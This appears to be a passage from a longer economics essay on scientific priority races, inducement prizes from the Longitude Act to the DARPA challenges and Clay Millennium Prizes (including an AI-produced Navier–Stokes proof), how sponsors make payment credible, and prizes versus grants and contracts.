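A patent race is closer to winner-take-all than a scientific race, because the winner's patent can stop the loser from using its own invention. In science the losing team can still publish, and everybody can use the result. *On Institutions that Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1997) describes this as the basic difference between the two systems. Science treats knowledge as a public good and uses priority to get people to disclose it, while technology treats it as private property, protected by patents and copyrights.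 Patent-race models that give the loser nothing therefore overstate the pressure on scientists, unless scientists believe that second place is worthless.

### Making it less costly to come second

PLOS journals and eLife offer "scoop protection", meaning they will consider a paper even if a rival has recently published the same result. Leonid Tiokhin, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, has modelled its effects with colleagues. He told Lab Manager, a trade magazine, that protection reduces the temptation to rush and gives researchers time to collect more data, but is "no panacea".

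In the example above, with an even chance of a rival and nothing for the loser, a scientist who can keep full credit by finishing within six months of the winner works for 1.2 years instead of 1.1. This protection makes little difference because there is still a deadline, and each further month of work is as likely as before to make the scientist miss it. Raising the loser's share of the credit to 80 per cent lengthens the work to 2.1 years. So it may matter more whether hiring committees and funders value the second paper than whether a journal will print it.

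Preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, let them claim a date for a result without waiting for a journal. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015) argues that this works in biology only if biologists accept a preprint as establishing priority. Otherwise a rival could read the preprint, rush a paper into a journal and take the credit. The paper predicts that scientists will compare results that appear within a couple of months of each other on quality, and treat them as joint discoveries if both deserve it. But preprints also let scientists claim priority sooner, so they could start the race earlier instead of slowing it down.

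Scientists also have reasons to hurry that these reforms don't address. Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) generally agreed that their colleagues publish too early, and blamed the need for output as well as competition. One said that when astronomers apply for time on the ALMA telescope, they are first asked what they did with their last allocation, so it helps to publish before the next deadline.

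## Inducement prizes from the Longitude Act to the DARPA Grand Challenge

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for solving a stated problem, whereas nobody promises scientists the credit they race for. The sponsor chooses the problem, the size of the reward and the test for a solution. Advocates of inducement prizes tend to argue from a few famous cases, above all the British rewards for finding longitude at sea.

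### The longitude rewards

Sailors could find their latitude from the height of the sun, but to find longitude they had to compare local time with the time at a fixed place such as Greenwich, and no clock kept time well enough on a rolling ship. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a clock that is two minutes wrong gives a longitude that is half a degree off, or 30 geographical miles at the equator. In 1707 four British warships ran aground off the Isles of Scilly with heavy loss of life, and in 1714 Parliament passed the Longitude Act, which offered up to £20,000. To earn the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree and practical at sea.

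John Harrison, a Yorkshire carpenter and clockmaker, presented his first design in 1730 and took a sea-clock to Lisbon in 1737. According to History Today's *Longitude*, newly found documents suggest that the clock arrived with an error far too large for the prize. That helps to explain why he did not compete then and spent another 24 years on research. He received some progress payments from the Board of Longitude, which judged claims to the prize.

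Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch known as H4, did far better. His son William took it to Jamaica in 1761, but the Board insisted on a second official trial. In 1764 the watch reached Barbados with an error of 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 geographical miles, after seven weeks, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. That was less than a third of the error the Act allowed.

The Board still doubted that a single watch made by an exceptional craftsman was a practical method. It had already advanced Harrison £2,500, and in October 1765 it paid him another £7,500, bringing the total to half the reward. In return he had to explain how the watch worked and hand over his timekeepers. The Board withheld the other half until somebody could show that such watches could be produced routinely (Oxford University Press, 2017). Harrison appealed to Parliament and the King, and received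 a further payment in 1773.

Diamandis (2009), writing for the X Prize Foundation, which he founded, lists Harrison as the principal winner of the longitude prize, while some economists say that it was never paid out. The first £10,000 was clearly prize money, since the Board paid it under the Act for a watch that had passed its trial. The payment of 1773 is harder to classify, because Harrison got it by bypassing the judges. *Law and Longitude*, a legal analysis of the dispute, finds that the Board's reading of the Act was reasonable, contrary to the popular view that it cheated him. Later events also give the Board some support, since H4 never went into regular production and the chronometers that navigators were using by the end of the century had quite a different design. Still, the Board got to decide what "practical" meant after it had seen the solution, and the next section discusses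 how that affects contestants' trust.

The prize money attracted others besides Harrison. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, use data on the inventors of marine chronometers to argue that the prize drew key inventors into the field and that progress payments helped them pay for research. Many of these inventors also took out patents, which the Act allowed, and so disclosed how their devices worked. In a draft of the same study, Nicholas (2015) reported that the timing of the Board's payments did not systematically affect entry or patenting, and that there were more patents after the Board closed in 1828, as makers went on refining the chronometer. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the prize drew attention to the problem better than it supports any effect of particular payments.

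### The Orteig Prize and the Ansari X Prize

Twentieth-century sponsors often avoided the Board's difficulty by choosing a target that anyone could check. In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927, less than two weeks after the French airmen Charles Nungesser and François Coli disappeared while attempting the flight from Paris. People who take such risks for a chance at $25,000 presumably want more than the money, and Lindbergh became one of the most famous people in the world.

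The X Prize Foundation adopted the same format in 1996, offering 10 million dollars for the first privately built craft to carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. The aircraft designer Burt Rutan's team won the prize, by then called the Ansari X Prize, in 2004. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, report that 26 teams together spent more than 100 million dollars.

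On average, each team spent ten times the roughly 385,000 dollars in prize money it could have expected if all the teams had been equally likely to win. In the basic contest models, contestants' combined spending never exceeds the prize on average, so the cash can explain at most about a tenth of what the teams spent. The rest must reflect other rewards, such as publicity, the hope of a business in space travel or the pleasure of building a rocket. Brunt and colleagues give no source for the total, and it does not separate the spending the prize caused from what wealthy backers would have spent on rockets anyway.

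### The DARPA Grand Challenges

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the American military. In 2004 it offered one million dollars for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got beyond eight miles, and DARPA kept the money.

DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in 2005. This time five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's team won. The 2007 Urban Challenge took place among other traffic on the streets of a mock city. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, Luciano Kay's report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, lists three payments for that race: two million dollars to Pittsburgh's Tartan Racing, one million to Stanford and half a million to Virginia's Victor Tango.

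DARPA paid out 5.5 million dollars in the two later races and nothing in the first. The 2004 entrants bore the cost of that failure but could apply its lessons the following year. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, later led Google's self-driving car project. The prizes don't account for all of this progress, since Carnegie Mellon University, the home of Tartan Racing, had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s.

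### A century of prizes for farm machinery

Single cases cannot show what inventors would have done without a prize. Brunt and colleagues studied this question using the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. Between 1839 and 1939, 15,032 inventions competed and the Society made 1,986 awards. It announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by measuring the force needed to pull a plough.

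The cash prizes were modest, averaging about a third of the price of one machine of the winning type. In 1848 the makers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. But a winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers, and the shows typically drew about 100,000 visitors.

Brunt and colleagues compared entries and patents within the same category of machinery in years with more and fewer prizes. This comparison could be biased if the Society offered prizes where invention was already active. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, which is unlikely to have matched changes in the pace of invention. Some inventors paid £50 to keep a patent in force after its third year, and those patents were probably more valuable than the ones that lapsed.

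| Change in the prizes announced | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Entrants, 1856–72 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the prize money | +7% | +12% | +0.8% | No clear effect |
| One more medal | +12% | No clear effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% | +16% | +23% |

The gold medal's effects are less certain than the table suggests, because the Society often offered a gold medal and a large cash prize together. When Brunt and colleagues hold prize money constant, the effect on patents falls to 12 per cent and the effect on renewed patents is no longer statistically significant. Over the whole century, they find no clear effect on patents. The evidence that prizes produced more invention therefore comes from 17 years, about ten categories of machinery and a few gold medals.

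Doubling the number of money prizes the Society offered increased entry by about 23 per cent, but raising their average value did not. This fits the idea that inventors wanted the endorsement more than the money.

To test whether prizes merely moved inventors from one kind of machine to another, Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered or patented repeatedly. Prizes did not significantly raise the odds that these people would switch categories. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because the prizes showed them what was in demand. The draft concludes that redirected effort cannot explain the increase, but the abstract of the version published in 2012 says that redirected effort explains part of it. Inventors may also have delayed a patent until the year when their category was eligible for prizes.

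The trials cost far more than the prizes. The Society awarded about £13,300 in cash (in 1871 prices) over the whole period, while an 1878 estimate put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year.

### Publicity, patents and cash

Honours for work already done seem to have a similar effect. After the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 in London, American patenting in the technologies that won prizes rose by 40 per cent compared with other exhibits. A comparison with technologies that *Scientific American* featured on its front page suggests that much of the benefit of such prizes comes from publicity.

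The Society of Arts, founded in 1754 and now the Royal Society of Arts, was a less successful sponsor. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, studied several thousand of its inducement prizes. The Society at first refused prizes to patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both a prize and a patent. An inventor with a commercially valuable machine would have had to give up a patent for a modest reward, so the best inventions may never have been entered. Khan writes in the abstract, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), that the Society came to regard its efforts as "futile" and turned to lobbying for a stronger patent system.

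*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed study of a modern prize. The researchers followed the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered 10 million dollars for cars that could be manufactured commercially and travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They interviewed teams and organisers, watched the main events and ran repeated surveys.

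*Using prizes to spur innovation* (MIT News, 2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, funded mostly by team members, friends and family. Together the teams spent far more than the purse, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. Entrants said they wanted publicity, new markets and fun, and many cared little about winning. People may understate their interest in money when a researcher asks, but the spending of those three teams is consistent with the entrants' answers. *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) also notes that some experts consider recognition and publicity more important than the cash.

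The organisers of the Automotive X PRIZE planned one class of vehicle and one race, but ended up with two divisions and two more races, and had to change the rules for teams that had already committed. Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE* reports that one winner received $5 million and two others $2.5 million each. Fiona Murray told MIT News that governments wrongly think prizes "come for free", when running one well is expensive. Her study describes how the prize worked, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of the engineering the prize caused.

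### Why lists of successes mislead

Prize advocates often list famous winners. *Driving Innovation via Incentive Prizes* (Shore 2008), an X Prize director's presentation to American presidential advisers, includes a French prize of 1783 for making soda from sea salt. Nicolas Leblanc developed a process that transformed the chemical industry, but he never received the prize.

Such lists also leave out the prizes that nobody won. Philip II of Spain offered a reward for finding longitude in 1567, and Philip III and the Dutch government made their own offers around 1600. Nobody won any of these rewards, though some smaller payments were made for partial progress. In 1745 the British Parliament offered £20,000, the same as the top longitude reward, for finding a north-west passage through Hudson's Strait to the Pacific. By the time Parliament repealed the 1745 Act in 1818, no ship had made the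 passage.

Whether a list counts a prize as a success also depends on when the list was made. Henry Kremer's 1959 prize for human-powered flight would have looked like a failure in 1976, but Paul MacCready won £50,000 in 1977 when his aircraft flew a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart.

In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) support their case for new AI research prizes with a table of 18 inducement prizes, including failures. Sponsors had awarded 12 of them, one prize had paid out only in part, two had ended without an award and three were still running. Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that inducement prizes have high success rates. Excluding the three unfinished prizes, the rate is 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent.

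The sample is a poor basis for that figure. Fifteen of the 18 prizes come from the X Prize Foundation, while the American government alone has supported more than 1,300, according to the paper. The foundation also picks targets that it expects somebody to reach, and a sponsor can raise its success rate by choosing easier problems. Diamandis said that a prize must be "audacious but achievable", according to Scientific American's *Automotive X PRIZE winners take a victory lap through New York City*.

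The table's categories also obscure failures. DARPA's races share one row, marked as awarded, so the table doesn't show that no one finished the 2004 race. All of Kaggle's contests share another row. The table counts the Netflix Prize as a success, although Netflix never used the winning entry.

Cuéllar and colleagues report a median of three years from launch to award, counting only prizes that sponsors awarded in full. The two failed prizes, a genomics prize and the Google Lunar prize, ran for seven and eleven years. Including those two and the partly awarded prize raises the median to four years.

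The fundamental problem in judging what a prize achieved, according to *Innovation inducement prizes*, is estimating how innovation would have developed without it. Some winners would have done the work anyway, and a field can progress even if no one claims its prize. The X Prize Foundation cancelled its $10 million genomics prize in 2013 because companies were already making sequencing fast and cheap without it.

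## Judged and scored prizes, and whether the sponsor will pay

A sponsor can leave contestants unpaid by cancelling the prize, or by letting them finish and then finding fault with their work. Suppose the hospital promises 100,000 dollars for a reliable model and a team delivers one. The hospital now has what it wanted, and it can save 100,000 dollars by declaring the model unreliable.

Teams that foresee this will value the prize less. In the earlier raffle, five teams enter if each could make 4,000 dollars elsewhere, and together they do 80,000 dollars' worth of work. If they think the hospital has only a 64 per cent chance of paying, the prize is worth 64,000 dollars to them. Four teams then enter and do 12,000 dollars' worth of work each, or 48,000 in total. An honest hospital also loses this work if teams cannot tell that it is honest, so it gains from a rule that makes cheating difficult.

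### Three rules for paying

| Rule | What the sponsor promises | What an outsider can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry wins | To pay a fixed sum to somebody | Whether it paid | The best entry may be poor, or the winner may be the sponsor's friend |
| Threshold | To pay a team that reaches a stated target | Whether the team reached it, if the target is measurable | The sponsor can dispute a vague target |
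| Bidding | To pay the winner the price it asked for | The bid and the payment | The sponsor may secretly use a model it did not buy |

Under Taylor's rule, the best entry always wins the prize, so the hospital saves nothing by calling every entry mediocre. It still has to resist giving the prize to its own staff or a friendly supplier, and it must not reserve the right to withhold the prize if no entry is good enough. That clause is common, and it gives the hospital a reason to underrate the entries to avoid paying.

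Under this rule, the sponsor sometimes pays for a bad result. A threshold prevents that. DARPA paid no prize in 2004 because no vehicle finished its desert course. A threshold works well for a target such as 85 per cent accuracy on data that a third party holds. It works badly for a target such as "a reliable model", because the hospital would decide whether it owed the prize.

Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale analysed the third rule in 2003. Each team delivers a model and names the prize it wants, and the hospital picks the offer worth the most to it after subtracting the prize. If the hospital can use only the model it pays for, it has no reason to understate quality, because it is choosing for itself.

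For example, suppose a model worth v dollars to the hospital costs a team v²/625,000 dollars to build. A model worth 100,000 dollars then costs 16,000, and one worth 200,000 costs 64,000. With two teams, both randomize in equilibrium, as in the all-pay auction. Each builds a model whose value is equally likely to be anything from zero to 312,500 dollars and asks for half that value. On average, the hospital pays about 104,000 dollars for a model worth about 208,000, a net gain of about 104,000.

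The best fixed prize in this example is 100,000 dollars, which gives the hospital a net gain of 100,000. Bidding has a larger advantage if the hospital misjudges the prize, because the hospital's net gain falls to about 91,000 dollars with a prize of 50,000 and to 83,000 with a prize of 200,000. When teams name their own prizes, the hospital does not have to guess. Che and Gale proved that an auction between two suppliers is the best design in a large class of contests. Their model leaves out luck, a weakness it shares with the other arguments for two finalists.

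### Scores and panels

All three rules require deciding which entry is best or whether one is good enough. A scored prize is decided by a measurement fixed in advance, and a judged prize by a panel's opinion. *Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) reports that sponsors use panels for open-ended data exploration and for prototypes, which a program can't easily evaluate. Five of the eight contest platforms it compares supported judging panels.

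A score takes little work to apply, and teams can predict it before they submit. Outsiders can also repeat the measurement and catch a sponsor that cheats. Teams can game a score, though. A panel of judges can notice that a model is needlessly complicated or that its accuracy depends on a leak in the data, but it is hard to show that a panel's opinion was dishonest, or even wrong.

Panels also disagree with one another. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review 166 submitted papers. The committees disagreed on 43. Each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so one committee rejected more than half of those the other accepted. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 43 reviewers rated 25 applications for American medical research grants. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike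 than two reviewers' ratings of different applications. That result probably exaggerates the problem, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and reviewers find it harder to rank good proposals, as prize panels often must, than to separate good ones from bad.

Noisy judging can pick the wrong winner, and it also weakens incentives. In the Lazear–Rosen example, luck has a standard deviation of two points of accuracy, and an extra point is worth about 14,100 dollars to a team. If a single judge's errors also have a standard deviation of two points, an extra point is worth only about 10,000 dollars. Averaging the scores of five judges who err independently raises that to about 12,900 dollars.

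Adding judges does not correct a bias they all share. In a 2016 study of a grant competition at a medical school, Kevin Boudreau and three co-authors assigned evaluators to proposals at random. Evaluators gave lower scores to very novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. If the hospital's panel also scores very novel proposals lower, teams will avoid new methods.

Favouritism lowers effort even among contestants it benefits. Suppose two equally able teams enter the raffle, and both believe that the panel will count only half of one team's work. Each then spends about 22,200 dollars instead of 25,000, and the disfavoured team wins one time in three. Teams can also try to please the panel, for instance by polishing the write-up or flattering the judges' known opinions, much as teams in a scored contest tune a model for the test.

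A threshold prize is safest when entries are scored, because a team can show that it reached the target. If the sponsor needs a panel, it is safer to award the prize to the best entry, because the sponsor then pays the same amount even if the judges pick the wrong team.

### Making the promise credible

Sponsors can put the prize in escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases it when somebody wins. Escrow protects winners if the sponsor runs out of money, but the sponsor may still be tempted to reject good entries if it gets the money back when nobody wins. Agreeing to give an unclaimed prize to charity removes that temptation. A sponsor can also insure the prize, as the organisers of the Ansari X Prize did for their 10 million dollars, but then the insurer gains if nobody wins, so the target has to be clear.

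Independent judges help ensure that the sponsor pays if their decision is binding and they don't depend on the sponsor for future work. A platform can fill this role for scored prizes. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens report that 317 of the 367 AI contests they counted in 2023 ran on a third-party platform, counting only contests that had more than 1,000 dollars in prizes or a link to a conference.

Published rules work only if they settle the cases that later come up. The Board of Longitude had a published rule, but its dispute with Harrison was over the meaning of the word "practical". For a scored prize, the hospital can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden answers before the contest starts, so that anyone can later check that the hospital did not change them.

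A sponsor that expects to run more contests has its own reason to pay. Suppose the hospital gains 100,000 dollars from each contest it runs honestly, and that nobody would enter again after it broke a promise. If each contest has a probability p of leading to another, the hospital can expect p/(1 − p) more contests. If p is above one half, the hospital would expect to lose more than it saved by withholding a 100,000-dollar prize. Numerai, an investment fund that runs regular tournaments for predicting share prices, is this kind of sponsor. By its own account, it had paid out more than 48 million dollars as of 2024. Its record of paying matters more than most sponsors' because entrants must stake the fund's own cryptocurrency and can lose it.

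Reputation gives little protection when a sponsor holds a single large contest, and none when it goes bankrupt.

### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its views on the future of AI. The largest prizes were for arguments that changed the Fund's probabilities by a stated amount. For example, the Fund estimated a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from loss of control over advanced AI if such AI was developed by 2070, and it offered a prize for an argument that moved this estimate below 7 or above 35 per cent.

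This was a threshold rule with a numerical target, but only the Fund could observe the number. A contestant with a convincing argument had no way to prove that the staff had changed their minds. The Fund partly addressed this by offering separate prizes judged by a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It also had a reputation to protect as a repeat sponsor with a large programme of grants.

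FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, six weeks before the deadline for entries, and the Fund's staff had resigned the day before. Contestants lost their prizes because the Fund became unable to pay, not because of unfair judging. Its safeguards had all concerned whether it would be willing to pay. Escrow might have protected the money, but this is uncertain because FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover some of what the company had given away.

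Open Philanthropy, another large funder in the field, announced a replacement contest within weeks and held it in 2023. Its prizes totaled 225,000 dollars, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize. Contestants who had already started could still use their work, but for a much smaller reward.

### The Clay Millennium Prizes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered one million dollars for the solution of each of seven mathematical problems. It has set aside the whole seven million, but its other commitments are weak. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text adopted in 2018, sets four conditions:

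- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
- It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

The institute alone decides whether a solution meets the last two conditions. It can change the rules, doesn't have to explain a rejection, and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. Under the rules, a solution that meets every condition only "may" win. A mathematician who was turned down would have very little evidence to show a court.

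The Clay Mathematics Institute's record is the best assurance that it will pay. In 2010 it awarded Grigori Perelman the prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture, even though he had posted his proof online and never sent it to a journal. He declined the money. Waiting before making an award also allows time to find mistakes, which can take years in a long proof.

The Navier–Stokes problem is now a test of these rules. It concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof together. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, but nobody formally claims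 one, since the institute accepts no submissions and considers only published work. OpenAI released the proof on its own website, and even if a qualifying journal had published it that day, the earliest possible award would be in September 2028.

Some mathematicians may see the outside force as a loophole. Scientific American reported that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts had imagined it without the force. The official description has four versions of the problem, and the two about flows that break down allow a force. The rules also leave the institute little room to compromise. For five of the seven problems, it can pay a small consolation prize if a counterexample shows only that the question needs rewording, but a Navier–Stokes solution in either direction has to go through the standard evaluation. The institute still has discretion to decide that the proof does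 not answer the question, but it would then be rejecting a version it published.

The proof is slowly gaining acceptance. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is about as precise as a scoring rule can be, yet it did not settle the matter. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof differs from the written one. In one lemma, the written version needs four extra derivatives to control a quantity, while the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

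The written argument has had some independent support. Lei and Ren (2026) began a more readable account of the proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and called OpenAI's work a major advance on the prize problem. They completed the construction in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). The institute may count independent articles like these as evidence of general acceptance. But the Israeli newspaper Globes, summarizing a BBC report from 2 December in *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, says that researchers have less confidence in this proof than in a recent AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems.

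The institute would also have to decide who deserves credit. Its rules let it recognise, or include in the award, people whose earlier published ideas were crucial. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years developing ways to make fluids break down by applying a force, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who built on that work, has publicly argued that the two deserve the credit for the key ideas. OpenAI's method is not entirely theirs, though. According to Lei and Ren, the earlier constructions amplify finer and finer layers of oscillation, while OpenAI's uses short pulses to supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks.

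On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown with no outside force. If the paper holds up, it would answer the loophole objection. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that the two had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

The institute has been careful not to commit itself. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's claim, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation process was "deliberately unhurried". Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, acknowledged that the rules date from a time when computer-checked proofs were much less developed. It nevertheless stood by their principles, which it described as correctness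 and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It announced no award. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said of the Riemann prize that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

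## Prizes, grants or contracts

A mathematician who works on a Clay problem for ten years and fails bears the whole cost of that failure. A sponsor could instead pay for the ten years in advance and bear the cost itself. It has three main ways to pay for research:

- A grant pays before the work, and the funder picks the researcher.
- A prize pays after the work, and researchers decide for themselves whether to compete.
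- A contract pays a chosen supplier for a specified result.

The choice among prizes, grants and contracts depends largely on who can best bear the risk and who knows which approaches are promising. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) cites a drug-industry estimate that fewer than one in five drug projects succeeds. A reward paid only for successful drugs therefore has to be at least five times the average cost of a project to cover the failures. A large company can spread that risk over many projects, but a university group with one project cannot.

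Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, points out that a grant may pay the researcher regardless of output, while a prize rewards output and so encourages effort that the funder cannot see.

### Wright's comparison

Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. His contracts pay teams for doing the research, so they resemble grants. According to Maurer and Scotchmer, all the researchers in his model have the same idea, and only the sponsor is uninformed.

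Suppose each attempt at the hospital's problem costs a team 9,000 dollars and works one time in five, independently of the others, and a working model is worth 100,000 dollars. The best number of attempts is four. The fourth adds about 10,200 dollars of expected value, while a fifth would add only 8,200. If the hospital offers a prize of 100,000 dollars, nine teams enter, because each expects to win 9,600. The hospital could pay four teams a total of 36,000 dollars to do the research, or attract four with a prize of 64,000, which would cost it about 37,800 on average. A well-informed hospital therefore gets much the same result either way.

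Now suppose the teams know that the method has only a one in twenty chance of working, but the hospital still believes the chance is one in five. Four research contracts would cost 36,000 dollars and buy a 19 per cent chance of success, worth about 18,600 dollars. The 64,000-dollar prize would attract no teams and so cost nothing. But if the method has a one in two chance of working, the same prize attracts seven teams when three would be best. A prize therefore protects an uninformed sponsor from paying for an unpromising idea, but it can lead too many teams to work on a promising one.

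A patent requires even less of the sponsor, because the market sets the reward. But the patent holder charges more than it costs to copy the model, so some hospitals go without it. Maurer and Scotchmer show that a prize equal to the patent's expected profit gives the same incentive without the high price, provided a court can verify the invention's value. Sponsors can misjudge that value. John Hyatt invented celluloid to win a billiard-ball manufacturer's prize, then realised it had wider uses and took out a patent instead.

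Paying teams directly has a further advantage when they can learn from each other. Contestants have a reason to hide their results, while a public funder can compare the results of the teams it pays and move money to whatever is working. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of nuclear fusion, where funding around the world shifted towards the Russian tokamak design after it did well in trials in the 1960s.

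### Can the funder pick the best team?

In Wright's model every team has the same idea, so it does not matter which team the sponsor picks. Now suppose that one of five teams has a method with an 80 per cent chance of working, and the other four have methods with a 20 per cent chance. Each team knows its own chances, an attempt costs 20,000 dollars, and a working model is again worth 100,000.

A grant of 20,000 dollars to the strong team gives the hospital an expected gain of 60,000 dollars. The same grant to a weak team gives it an expected gain of zero, because a 20 per cent chance of 100,000 dollars is worth 20,000 dollars, the cost of the grant.

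With a prize, the teams bear the risk. Suppose they will spend 20,000 dollars only if they expect at least 30,000 in return. A prize of 37,500 dollars is then just enough to attract the strong team, while a weak team could expect at most 7,500 and stays out. The hospital expects a gain of 80,000 − 30,000 = 50,000 dollars, even if it does not know which team is strong.

| Hospital's chance of picking the strong team | Expected gain from a grant | Expected gain from a prize |
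|---|---|---|
| 20% (a random choice) | $12,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 83% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $50,000 |

The grant is better only if the hospital picks the strong team more than five times in six. If the teams disliked risk more and required an expected 40,000 dollars, that threshold would fall to two in three.

A prize does not always attract the team with the lowest cost. In Maurer and Scotchmer's example, two firms have costs of 60 and 70 dollars, and a prize of 100 dollars attracts only one of them, possibly the one with the higher cost.

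Maurer and Scotchmer also describe an auction that would pick the better team. Each team reports the surplus it can deliver, which is the value of its model minus its cost, and the team with the highest surplus wins. It receives the value of its model minus the other team's reported surplus. If one team can build a model worth 100,000 dollars for 30,000, and its rival can build one worth 90,000 for 40,000, the first team wins and receives 50,000. The rival could win by exaggerating its surplus, but it would then receive 20,000 dollars for work that costs it 40,000. Only one team does the work, so none of it is duplicated. The auction works only if a court can verify the model's value, and they know of no sponsor that has used it.

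### Teams that cannot pay their own way

The prize of 37,500 dollars does not attract the strong team if that team is a university group with only 10,000 dollars to spend. Suppose the hospital pays half the costs of any team that pays the other half. The group now risks 10,000 dollars, so by the same rule it needs an expected prize of 15,000, which requires a prize of 18,750. The hospital's expected gain rises to 55,000 dollars, because it bears more of the risk itself and no longer has to compensate the team for bearing it. The weak teams still stay out, since they would have to risk their own money too. Maurer and Scotchmer likewise argue that when public money supports industrial research, requiring companies to match it helps avoid ill-conceived projects.

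The hospital has to check that the team spent its half. Maurer and Scotchmer doubt that accounts can show this, since researchers spread their time over many projects and could report a beach trip as a conference. Providing computing time avoids part of the problem, and the UK government's Alignment Project offers it alongside its grants.

Subsidies can also make a contest more even. Fu, Lu and Lu showed in 2012 that grants can increase competition between researchers with unequal capital. In the earlier raffle, a company with a cost of 1,000 dollars per unit of work and a university group with a cost of 2,000 did 33.3 units in total for a prize of 100,000 dollars. If the hospital pays half of the group's costs and cuts the prize to 80,000 dollars, it spends the same amount. Both teams then do 20 units, so the total rises to 40, although the company does slightly less.

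### Why researchers do the work after they have been paid

A researcher who has already received a grant could keep the money and do nothing. Maurer and Scotchmer explain why most do not. A funder can refuse to pay a researcher again, and that threat is strongest for people with many ideas. In their model, a researcher has λ ideas a year, each of which would earn a grant of size ρ and cost c to carry out. Cheating saves c now and loses future profits worth λ(ρ − c)/r, where r is the yearly interest rate. The researcher therefore does the work if

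c ≤ ρ·λ/(λ + r)

With a grant of 100,000 dollars, a cost of 90,000 dollars and an interest rate of 5 per cent, anyone who has an idea at least every 2.2 years will do the work. If the grant rises to 110,000 dollars, an idea every 4.4 years is enough. Less creative researchers would take one grant without doing the work, so they do not stay in the system for long.

The threat of losing future funding works for a national science agency, which researchers expect to need again, but does little for a hospital that funds one project. The basic model assumes that honest researchers never fail. If they can fail, a funder that cuts off everyone who fails will also drive away people who take on difficult problems.

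### A prize and a contract together

After the contest, the hospital still needs somebody to install and maintain the winning model. It could pay the winning team a cash prize and give the maintenance contract to the cheapest supplier, or it could make the contract part of the reward. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) work out the best combination of prize and contract.

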